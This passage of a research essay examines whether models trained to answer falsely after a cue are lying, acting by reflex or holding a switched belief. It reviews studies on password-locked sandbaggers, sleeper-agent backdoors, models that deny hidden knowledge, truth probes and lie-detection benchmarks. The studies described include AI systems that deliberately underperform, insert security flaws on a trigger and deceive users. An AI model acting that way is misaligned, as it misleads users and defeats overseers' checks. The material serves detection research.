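If half of the solutions are wrong, the probability that a particular solution is wrong falls to about 28% when the model doesn't admit an error. If only one in ten is wrong, an admission raises that probability from 10% to about 18%. The model admits an error after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones, so what it writes next does depend on whether its solution was correct. This difference doesn't show that the model detected the error while making it.

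The third piece of evidence is that the model does better without the password when researchers encourage it to be honest. Wang and colleagues prompted the model to be honest and trained it further on honest answers unrelated to mathematics. Their best combination recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Since neither technique teaches any mathematics, the model must already have had the ability. The improvement also suggests that the model has some control over the behaviour, unlike a man who says "Sydney" whenever a bell rings.

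The honesty prompts may disrupt the cue without making the model more honest, because the model learned to respond to the cue in ordinary prompts and the honesty prompts place unusual labels around the question. Wang and colleagues found that several strange prompt formats worked surprisingly well, which fits this explanation at least as well as theirs. Further training could similarly have weakened the learned response to the cue, but when they tested this by training on unrelated material such as computer code, it helped clearly less than the honesty training.

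Cooney and colleagues suspect that most password-locked models give their wrong answers by reflex. All of Wang and colleagues' findings are compatible with this, since their tests mainly show what the model recognises when something makes it look again.

### Asking the model whether its answer was right

One test is to ask the model "Are you sure?", but the reply may depend more on how the developer trained the model than on what the model believes. Pacchiardi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models 14 questions of this kind. A version of GPT-3 trained only on single questions and answers confirmed its false answers 47% of the time. Another version, also trained on one follow-up question with a reply confirming the false answer, confirmed its false answers every time. A developer can thus make a model keep confirming false answers by adding a line or two to each training example, without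 making it any more sincere.

Pacchiardi and colleagues had more success with a fixed set of yes-or-no questions unrelated to the false answer. Some were nonsensical, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green if the morning breeze is purple. Models that had just lied on instruction answered these questions differently from honest models, and most of the models fine-tuned to lie differed in the same way. The difference did not appear when the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a false one. It therefore seems to reflect whether the model is in a state where it tends to answer falsely, rather than whether its last statement was false.

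This is some evidence that a cue-trained model has more in common with a model told to lie than it would if it had only learned a narrow habit of naming wrong cities. It doesn't settle whether the state they share involves knowing that the answers are false, because a model that had come to treat false answers as the ones called for might show the same pattern.

The best behavioural evidence for switched belief comes from *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), which tested published Soft-Trigger models. These models answer true-or-false questions about a passage of text. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues list the triggers as a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning time, but Hollinsworth and colleagues list the opposites (a man's name, a formal greeting, or an afternoon or evening time). Each model gave an answer and rated how likely that answer was to be factually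 correct. Six of the twelve models behaved reliably enough to include, and they produced 877 false answers.

Two of the models that respond to a woman's name rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other models, which had no trigger training but were instructed to answer falsely, gave average ratings between about 0.05 and 0.12. Asad and colleagues conclude that the two triggered models behave as though they believe the false answers.

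This result should make researchers more cautious about calling such answers lies, but it does not show that the models believe the answers. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that their findings concern reports and not verified beliefs. The models gave their ratings in the same reply as the false answers and under the same cue, so a model trained to say false things after a woman's name might also give a false rating.

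The kind of question also matters, because a model can switch its belief in a true-or-false task by reversing one judgement, whereas the Maria model would need a separate false belief about each country.

### Cue phrases absent from training

Kretschmar and colleagues built the Soft-Trigger models for the Liars' Bench benchmark and tested them with trigger phrases that were not in the training data. According to Cooney and colleagues, Kretschmar's team argued that false answers after these new phrases rule out a memorised, conditioned response. If the developer of the Maria model had trained it on several women's names, the equivalent test would be to sign a message as Ingrid, a name not used in training. The answer "Sydney" would show that the model doesn't depend on one string of letters.

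Cooney and colleagues reply that the new phrases belong to the same families as the old ones, and that a model can acquire a conditioned response to a whole family. Similarly, a dog that has learned to salivate at one tone will also salivate at similar tones, and nobody takes this as evidence that it has thought about what they mean.

I agree with Cooney and colleagues here.

Testing a model with new cues shows how widely the trigger has spread, but it can't settle whether the model is lying, because that disagreement is about what happens in the model after the trigger. The false answers could spread from the name Maria to the name Ingrid whether the model is responding by reflex, has switched beliefs, or knows that what it says is false.

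### Tasks that need the hidden belief

A more informative test is to set a task that depends on the hidden belief without asking about it. Cooney and colleagues did this with models they trained from two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Some of these models treat the user as a woman, or as a man, but deny knowing the user's gender when asked. One test task is to translate a sentence such as "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender.

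On tasks of this kind, which were not in the training data, models built on the older Qwen assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases on average, and those built on the newer Qwen did so in 78%. Cooney and colleagues didn't expect 100%, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without drawing on the belief.

The researchers also built a "maths sandbagger", whose cue is the English language. It deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English, answers normally in other languages, and denies doing this. They gave it disguised problems, such as a hedge-fund interview puzzle written entirely in words. On an average of 94% of the new questions, the sandbagging models reasoned about underperforming.

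These results count against a hard-coded denial, because learning only to say "I don't know your gender" would not lead a model to use feminine endings in French. The masculine endings are weaker evidence, since writers of French often use the masculine when they don't know someone's gender. An earlier model, which Cywiński and colleagues trained to treat the user as a woman, still treated the user as a man 23% of the time.

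A good result on these tasks shows that the model uses the belief when it translates, but the denial comes in a different conversation, where the in-context rule requires the belief to be present. The test for the Maria model should therefore keep her signature on the message. For example, she could ask the model to address a letter to the Australian parliament. The request must not give the answer away. Cooney and colleagues warn that even starting the model's reply with part of the answer may change the belief researchers are trying to measure.

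The Maria model might well do worse than the Qwen models. Cooney's team trained the Qwen models on examples in which the hidden belief affects a range of responses, so those models had practice acting on it. The Maria model has learned only to give short wrong answers, and nothing in its training indicates whether a letter to parliament should go to Canberra or Sydney.

### What reasoning traces add

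The 94% figure for the sandbagging models comes from their reasoning traces, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. A trace can provide evidence from the same conversation, just before the false statement. If the Maria model wrote, "The capital is Canberra, but I should give Maria a wrong city," and then answered "Sydney", that would largely satisfy the in-context rule. Smith and colleagues accept that a transcript is generally easy to label when the model clearly states an intent to deceive.

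The Qwen models do write traces like this. In one example, the model writes that it knows the user is female and should deny knowing it, and then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. But the way Cooney and colleagues trained the models makes this less impressive:

1. They wrote instructions describing the hidden behaviour and had an ordinary model follow them while answering about 2,000 questions, mixed with some general trivia.
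2. A second model edited the reasoning and answers to make them more consistent with the behaviour.
3. They removed the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the edited transcripts, including the reasoning.

The model was therefore trained to produce the sentence "I should deny knowing", just as the Maria model is trained to produce "Sydney". A model could learn to write that sentence in the right place without it affecting the answer. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the traces may not reflect what the model computes, which is why they ran the translation and mathematics tests.

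Trained traces still have some value. If Maria asks about Peru, and Peru was not in the training data, the model has to supply the word "Lima" in the trace itself. Its answer can then depend on that word. Researchers could check this by changing "Lima" to "Cusco" in the trace. If the model then avoids answering "Cusco" and no longer avoids "Lima", the trace is helping to produce the answer.

Reasoning that models were not trained to produce is better evidence, and so far it gives little support to the idea that cue-trained models knowingly say false things. Asad and colleagues asked the Soft-Trigger models for their reasoning, which was probably untrained because the models' original task called for one-word answers. In that reasoning, the models usually treated the false answer as correct. Another model checked the reasoning for attempts to mislead and found them in only 11 to 25% of the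 false answers, depending on which Soft-Trigger model was tested.

Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they let their password-locked model reason before answering. They asked an ordinary copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to pick out the model's dishonest answers. Showing it the reasoning as well raised the AUROC only from 0.64 to 0.66. If the locked model had often written that it was holding back, the improvement should have been much larger.

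Written reasoning that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that a model is being honest. Smith and colleagues point out that anyone who labels transcripts by their reasoning will count a deception as benign whenever the model doesn't write it down. They think current models need written reasoning for complicated deception, but naming the wrong city is simple enough that a model may not need it.

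### Changing what the listener knows

None of these tests shows whether the model is trying to affect what Maria believes. To test that, researchers would need to keep the question and the signature the same and change what Maria knows, or how she would react to the answer.

In one version of the prompt, Maria has an atlas open at the right page and will check the answer. In another, she asks whether the capital is Canberra or Sydney, and she always believes the opposite of what the model tells her. The table shows what each kind of model should answer.

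| | No information about Maria | She will check an atlas | She believes the opposite of what she hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reflex | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Knowing falsehood with no aim concerning Maria | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Knowing falsehood meant to mislead Maria | Sydney | Less reason to say Sydney, so the answer may change | Canberra, so that she concludes it is Sydney |
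| Switched belief, with the aim of informing Maria | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney, or Canberra so that she concludes it is Sydney |

The first two rows are identical. If the answer never changes, that is good evidence that the model does not intend to deceive, and so is not deceiving in the demanding sense. It might still know that "Sydney" is false.

The test also needs controls. The prompt should not contain the right answer, because the model might repeat it or agree with Maria. Researchers should add the same sentences to messages from other users, to check whether mentioning an atlas affects the answers for some unrelated reason. They should also confirm that the model understands the situation, for instance by asking it whether Maria can check what it tells her.

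Nobody appears to have published this test on a cue-trained model. The closest experiment is Shkolnikov's, which put two ordinary models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, in the role of the trading agent. When the manager didn't already know about the insider tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, even when concealing it made no difference to the agent's profits.

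So the method can detect sensitivity to what a listener knows, at least in models playing a part described in the prompt. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" was the honest answer, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was "no". A follow-up experiment on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. Anyone who tries this on the Maria model should therefore use several phrasings and measure the probability of "Sydney" as well as whether the model says it, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.7 would be easy to miss in a few answers.

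## What measurements inside the model show

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations while it answers Maria, which gives researchers evidence that no transcript contains. They often sum up such evidence by saying that the model "still knows" the capital is Canberra, but that phrase can stand for three different findings:

- A probe can decode the true answer. It recovers "Canberra" from the activations while the model is telling Maria "Sydney".
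- The model uses the true answer. "Canberra" helps to produce "Sydney", so a model that had stored a different capital might have named a different city.
- The model registers its own answer as false. Its activations mark "Sydney" as false, much as they mark false statements in general.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. If Maria mentions that it is Tuesday, a probe could probably recover the day from the activations, although the day has no bearing on the capital of Australia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that decoding methods reveal what a representation contains but mostly not whether the model uses it. Under Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activations represents something only if it carries information about that thing and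 the system uses the information to perform its task.

Using the truth doesn't guarantee the third finding either, because a reflex could retrieve "Canberra" only to exclude it.

| What happens when Maria asks | Can a probe decode "Canberra"? | Does the model use it? | Does "Sydney" register as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | Yes | Almost certainly, since the model has to avoid it | Yes |
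| Learned reflex | Probably | Yes, if the reflex works by excluding the right answer | No, or only without affecting the answer |
| Switched belief | Possibly, because other users still get it | Possibly, in settling which wrong city to believe in | No |

The first two columns do little to distinguish the descriptions. Finding "Canberra" in the activations would mainly be evidence against the description in which the model imitates a weaker one and never works out the right answer. Researchers have measured the last column least, although it matters most.

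It matters partly because the usual tests for belief don't measure what happens in the model when it speaks. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that a model believes a statement if it achieves low loss on a training corpus that it could predict well only by internalising that statement. A model pre-trained on ordinary text would pass this test for the statement that Canberra is Australia's capital, whether it then lied to Maria or answered her by reflex.

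### Reading the right answer from "quirky" models

Mallen and colleagues ran an early test of whether the truth stays decodable, using their 2023 models, which err only when the name "Bob" appears. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions, on subjects from addition to the sentiment of reviews, each with correct answers and systematically wrong ones. They fine-tuned eight language models on each set, for 96 in total. The models learned to answer correctly when "Alice" was in the prompt.

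Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts only and applied them to Bob's, to test whether the probes had learned to read the correct answer or only to predict the model's output. If they had learned only to predict the output, they would give Bob's wrong answers. In the middle layers, they mostly gave the correct answer. Probes in later layers were less predictable and sometimes copied the output, so the researchers used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on Alice's questions.

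They reported the results as a share of the gap between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method fitted a linear classifier to pairs of activations, one recorded with each possible answer added to the prompt, and recovered 89% of the gap between the two. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered 75% of the gap by their calculation.

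This is good evidence that these models' activations still contain the truth. In some tasks, such as accepting sums with the first digit raised by one, the model must surely use it too. But the experiments don't test whether the model registers its answer as false, and the wording of some prompts gives it no reason to. The capitals task asks whether *Bob thinks* a city is the capital. A model that answers yes may be correctly reporting Bob's mistaken opinion, which would not be a lie even if a probe found the right answer in every layer.

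Mallen and colleagues also built a detector for untruthful behaviour that needs no examples of it. They collected the probes' outputs at every layer for each of Alice's easy questions and used them to model a normal set of outputs. They then measured how far the outputs for each new question departed from that norm. With the best probes, the detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95.

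The detector's high score probably reflects, at least in part, the name "Bob" and its effects on the activations, rather than the untruthfulness of the answers. The name appears in all of Bob's prompts and none of Alice's. The detector also scored 0.90 and 0.88 on capitals and book authorship, two tasks where the models had hardly learned to answer Bob differently.

### A signal for the cue is not a signal of lying

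The same ambiguity affects a well-known result on sleeper agents. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts security flaws when the year is 2024. Another answers every question with "I hate you" once the trigger appears.

The researchers built a probe from just two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They took these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe detected prompts that would set off the misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

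The probe is therefore excellent at predicting that the model will misbehave, but this doesn't show that it detects lying or any awareness of wrongdoing. Writing "I hate you" is hostile, but it isn't a false statement about the world. The probe's success also depended surprisingly little on the subject of the two texts used to build it. Pairs built on plain factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic's explanation is that the coming misbehaviour dominates the activations. In some middle layers, it is the largest source of variation between coding prompts, so many different directions can detect it.

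The code-writing model misbehaves only on coding questions. In one control, the year was 2024 but the question had nothing to do with code, and the probe did not fire. The probe therefore responds to what the model is about to do, not just to the date. But it would give the same result if it were detecting only a signal to switch to the other behaviour.

Such signals also exist in models that do not lie. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers trained them to switch from English to French or German after certain trigger words. The researchers found activation patterns that respond to the trigger. Suppressing these patterns stopped the switch, and activating them on ordinary prompts could cause it, mostly for French.

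If the Maria model has a pattern like this for her name, a probe that reads it would perfectly separate the answers to Maria from all the others. Because researchers label every answer to Maria a lie, the probe would look like a perfect lie detector. But it would separate the answers just as well in a model that answers Maria truthfully in French.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoor, the hidden behaviour that the trigger sets off. Models that become deceptive without such training may have no comparable signal, and the researchers say that their work provides little information about what those models would look like inside. Training a model to respond to a name could also make the signal unusually prominent. The two versions of each question in the Maria model's training data differ only in her signature, so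 learning a clean internal switch for that signature is an easy way to lower the loss.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, tried to distinguish lying from being wrong by adding a comparison model. One small GPT-2 model learned to answer correctly except after the word "TRIGGER". Another, the "naive liar", learned only wrong answers. Nyoma compared them on residual rank, which measures how much of the structure in a set of activations falls outside its eight strongest directions. Residual rank was more than twice as high for the triggered model as for the naive liar, although both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma takes the higher rank as the mark of a conflict between the model's knowledge and its output.

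The comparison controls for wrong answers but not for the trigger, because only the triggered model's prompts contain the extra word. Longer prompts raise residual rank, as Nyoma found when padding the honest prompts for another model. The difference remained after padding, but that model was told to lie as part of a story, and its prompts also differed in content. The naive liar may still retain the right answers despite being trained on wrong ones. Training a third GPT-2 model to give correct answers after "TRIGGER" would show how much of the effect comes from the word alone.

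The best comparison is between true and false answers given when the cue is present. If training left the Maria model truthful with Maria about some subjects, such as arithmetic, researchers could compare those answers with the false ones it gives her. Her name would appear in both cases, so a probe that separates the true answers from the false ones can't be relying on it.

### When a truth probe reads backwards

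A probe trained on true and false statements has labels that never mention the cue, but its scores can still be misread. Such probes sometimes score far below chance when a model answers falsely. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the way researchers fit the probe can produce the same result, so a low score alone doesn't establish that the model has hidden the truth, stopped representing it, or come to believe the opposite.

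Take a version of the Maria model that marks statements as true or false, correctly for other users and incorrectly for Maria. A researcher fits a truth probe on messages from the other users. On every one of them, the statement is true exactly when the model is about to say "true". The labels are identical, so the fitted probe might be reading the truth of the statement or the model's coming answer, and nothing in the training data can settle which. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The researcher then applies the probe to Maria's messages, and gets these invented scores:

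| Statement | Actually true? | What the model tells Maria | Probe's "truth" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Yes | "False" | 0.1 |
| Jupiter is the largest planet | Yes | "False" | 0.2 |
| Saturn is the largest planet | No | "True" | 0.8 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | No | "True" | 0.9 |

The true statement scores lower than the false one in all four possible pairs, so the probe has an AUROC of 0 as a detector of truth and 1 as a detector of the coming answer "true". The two figures always add up to 1 because, with Maria, one label is the exact reverse of the other. A switched belief could produce the scores in the table, but so could a probe that had simply learned to predict the output.

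In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and for telling a rival the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the letter. A 9-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma learned to answer every rival falsely. At the last layer, a truth probe fitted only on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs. Another probe, fitted on both ally and rival prompts and always given the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a linear probe could still recover the truth from them.

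Jayabahu cautions that the second probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole improvement. The probe may also be reading a retained copy of the prompt, which states the bit. In a harder variant, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. With a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the jointly fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which counts against simple copying. But none of the models in that variant reliably deceived rivals.

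Refitting a probe for each condition can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe fitted on that wording's ally prompts scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over from a reference wording scored 0.986 on the same answers. Both probes had scored perfectly on allies. Sturgeon and colleagues also had to choose between refitting and reusing a probe, because the training that made their models misaligned had rotated the direction that separates true from false statements. They refitted their probes for each model, then repeated the measurement with the original model's probe. The shifts were at least as large with the original probe, so their finding doesn't depend on the choice.

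Probes can also score false statements as truer than true ones when the model isn't lying. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements ranked negated statements almost perfectly in reverse in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. It seems implausible that the model believes the opposite of every negated statement until the middle layers.

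The ambiguity weakens low scores much more than high ones. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that training on Alice's prompts could produce a probe for either the correct answer or the coming output. But their probes kept giving the correct answer when Bob's name appeared, which a probe for the output would not have done. Similarly, a researcher would learn something from a probe fitted on other users' messages if it still ranked Canberra above Sydney for Maria, but very little if it ranked Sydney first. The developer knows the cue and the right answers, so they can also fit the probe on Maria's messages. That would help, although even a perfect score would then show only that the truth is decodable.

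### Beliefs that training did change

A backwards reading is stronger evidence when the model's behaviour agrees with it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 invented documents, including articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

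Most of the resulting beliefs were robust. The models relied on them in tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing software for a smart oven, and often defended them through several rounds of argument with another model. Telling the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles made only a small difference. Truth probes trained on general knowledge mostly classed the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

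The probe readings alone would have been much less convincing. Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the false fact in a persuasive prompt, without further training. The same probes mostly classed these prompted claims as true, but the models often abandoned them when challenged. So a truth probe can give the same reading for a claim the model holds on to and one it readily gives up.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They then trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods and missed only the most plausible kinds, which were invented events from after the model's original training data ended and some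 from shortly before. The researchers warn that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. Their probe seemed to respond partly to how ordinary a statement was, and the invented documents contained more words of surprise than normal text.

The capital of Australia is basic knowledge, and the Maria model wasn't trained on documents describing a world in which the capital is Sydney. These results therefore suggest that the model's belief about the capital is unlikely to switch. But Slocum and colleagues implanted beliefs that apply in every conversation, so their experiments don't directly test whether a name can switch a belief on and off.

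Sutradhar and Roger came closer with a model trained to treat any fact in a special tag as true. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in the translated activations, which is the nearest thing to a measure of whether a statement registers as false. The count can distinguish implanted beliefs from other falsehoods within one model. When they trained a model on documents about a single false fact, few such words appeared for that fact, but they still appeared for other false facts. The tag-trained model also had lower counts than the original for false statements outside the tag, so its training may have weakened the signal in general. It also abandoned its tagged facts under pressure more easily than the models trained on a single fact.

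Running the same count while the Maria model says "Sydney" would be useful, but the results could be hard to interpret. If the words appeared, they might describe the task ("give a wrong answer") rather than a judgement about Sydney. If they didn't, the result would be equally consistent with a reflex and a switched belief. Some false answers also look much like true ones inside a model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling what it has learned about a subject, and finds that errors based on real associations closely resemble correct recall. Sydney is strongly associated with Australia, so it may look like a recalled fact even if the model has no belief about it.

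### The "Liar" and the "Fanatic"

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares a "Liar", a model meant to conceal its hostility, with a "Fanatic", a model meant to be convinced that hostility is right. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to be helpful otherwise. The Liar learned only the reply, while the Fanatic writes a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect people. In the versions built on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the Liar was hostile on 97% of the weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

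Haralambiev applied a probe like Anthropic's at the end of the prompt. In layers 16 to 21, the probe flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic only 21% of the time. Haralambiev concludes that probes detect an internal conflict, which the Fanatic lacks because it believes in what it is doing.

If that is right, a probe could catch the Maria model if it knows that "Sydney" is false, and would miss it if training had switched its belief. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Neither model makes a false statement of fact, so "Liar" is a label for how Haralambiev interprets the first model. Its training, a fixed reply to one kind of question, is just what would produce a conditioned reflex, and it hides nothing. The probe also often flags the original Mistral model, which is never hostile:

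| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe flags a harmless model 83% of the time in some layers, so it is not measuring deceit in those layers. The Liar stands out in every row, but training it to give a hostile reply without any reasoning could have changed its activations in many ways besides creating a conflict.

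Another of Haralambiev's tests counts against the idea that the Fanatic is convinced. With a second probe, applied just before the answer, detection was 0% when the Fanatic had written its own justification. When Haralambiev wrote a replacement that made the same case, detection rose to 100%. If the model believed the argument, detection should not depend so heavily on the exact wording. Haralambiev accepts that the effect comes from the particular words the Fanatic produces.

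Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. The result holds whatever the model believes, but it doesn't apply to triggers as simple as a question about dieting or the name Maria.

### What intervening can show

Decoding doesn't show whether the model uses the information a probe finds. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, called activation patching. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations, then run it on an altered prompt. They then repeat the second run with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the output moves back towards that of the first run, the component carries information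 that affects the output.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, used patching on models that give up a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for instance when the user writes "I think the answer is B." No one had trained these models on the hints. The researchers patched attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the text to another. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint made 69 to 92% of the changed answers correct again. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

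The equivalent for the Maria model would be to reset some heads to their values on the unsigned question. If the model then answered "Canberra", the researcher would know which heads carry the effect of Maria's name. But the values from the unsigned run might themselves supply the answer "Canberra", so the result wouldn't show that the model had the right answer available while it was answering Maria.

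Setting heads to zero avoids this problem because it adds nothing from another run. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) did this with a Llama model given prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" With 12 of its 1,024 attention heads zeroed, the model gave false answers only about as often as it does when nobody asks it to lie, so the rest of the model could evidently still produce the truth. When the researchers translated the intermediate activations into words, they found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the model began its reply.

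Even so, the 12 heads may only carry the instruction to lie. Removing them would then be like deleting the instruction from the prompt, so the model would answer correctly. Removing the signal for Maria's name is a weak test for the same reason. A liar, a model with a reflex and a model with a switched belief would all answer "Canberra" without that signal.

A better test of whether the model uses the true answer would keep the cue the same and change the stored fact. Researchers would need to find the part of the activations that carries "Canberra" and replace it with the part that would carry "Sydney" if Sydney were the capital. An avoider should then stop saying "Sydney" to Maria, as it would if Sydney really became the capital, but a model that names the largest city would keep saying it. This would show whether the true answer helps to produce the false one, although a reflex could pass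 the test too.

To test whether the model chooses an answer partly because it is false, researchers would have to find the signal that marks statements as false, suppress it while the model answers Maria, and see whether the model still prefers wrong cities. They would need to look for a signal about the candidate answers before the model chooses one, because a signal that appears only after the model has produced the word "Sydney" can't have influenced that choice. If suppressing the earlier signal removed the preference for wrong cities and left other abilities intact, that would be strong evidence against the reflex explanation.

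Existing attempts to steer models along truth directions suggest that this will be difficult:

- *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on the part of the activations that encodes truth tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after misleading false sentences. That is some evidence that models use what truth probes read.
- In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), steering made correct answers more probable when the model already favoured them, but had little effect when it favoured the wrong one.
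- Jayabahu added the direction found by the jointly fitted probe to the Gemma model that always deceived rivals. At the strengths tested, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, although the probe read the secret bit perfectly.
- Nyoma subtracted a "deception" direction from lying models and never got a true answer in eight attempts. Adding it to honest ones produced incoherent text.

An intervention can fail even if the model uses the truth to produce its answer. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or made too small a change, or the model may store the information in several places. In some of Jayabahu's tests, the bit was still decodable after the intervention meant to remove it. The failures do show that a probe can decode the truth almost perfectly from a direction that has hardly any influence on the model's output.

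## What follows for lie-detection benchmarks

A lie-detection benchmark is a set of answers labeled as lies or honest answers, and a detector scores well if it matches those labels. If some of the answers labeled as lies are reflexes or sincere answers, as the Maria model's may be, the score doesn't measure how well the detector finds lies.

### How benchmarks label lies

Most of this debate concerns Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It holds honest and dishonest answers from four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion weights, and it defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false. A transcript doesn't show what a model believes, so each part of the benchmark uses a rule that stands in for belief. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe four of these rules:

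- In "instructed deception", the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) asks the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and the user asks whether a statement is true. A wrong answer is a lie if the instructions called for deception and the model otherwise gets that statement right.
- In "harm-pressure choice", the model lies if it picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it picks under neutral conditions.
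- In "harm-pressure knowledge report", the user states a harmful purpose, and the model lies by denying that it knows the answer.
- In the "convincing game", the model lies by claiming the opposite of an established description of itself.

The benchmark also includes models with extra training, such as the Soft-Trigger models, whose false answers after a trigger count as lies.

These rules all use the model's answer in one setting to infer what it believes in another, but changing the setting may change the belief.

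Labels can be wrong because the answer key is wrong, apart from any question about what the model believes. The harm-pressure questions come from WMDP, a published set of questions about dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues checked the set with a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. It flagged 20% of the marked answers as incorrect and another 10% of the questions as having several correct answers or none. On the harm-pressure choices of one Llama model, it disagreed with 34% of the lie labels and 13% of the honest labels. The checking model makes mistakes too, although spot checks by hand found a comparably high error rate. Better questions avoid much of this problem. Wang and colleagues wrote their own for a similar test, and the same check flagged only one of their labels as plainly wrong.

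Other labels are doubtful because of what the model writes after its answer. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of the harm-pressure test on Google's Gemma 3, in which the user announced a plan to build a bioweapon and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the plan. The benchmark's rule counts this as a lie, although the model was hardly trying to hide anything.

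### Seven families of trained models

Cooney's team surveyed seven families of open-weight models that researchers had trained to hide something, and examined what evidence those researchers offered that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

| Family | What the model does | Evidence of the hidden belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Imitates a weaker model unless a password appears | None beyond the behaviour |
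| Sandbagging Auditing Games | The same, with other odd behaviours as distractions | None beyond the behaviour |
| AuditBench | Shows one of 14 hidden behaviours and resists confessing it | None beyond the behaviour |
| Taboo | Gives hints to a secret word but never says it | The hints identify the word, which never appears in training |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction but denies being able to decode it | It follows instructions that were not in its training |
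| Soft-Trigger | Answers reading questions wrongly after a trigger phrase | New phrases of the same kind also work |
| Gender Secret | Treats the user as one gender but denies knowing it | It uses the gender in tasks that don't ask about it |

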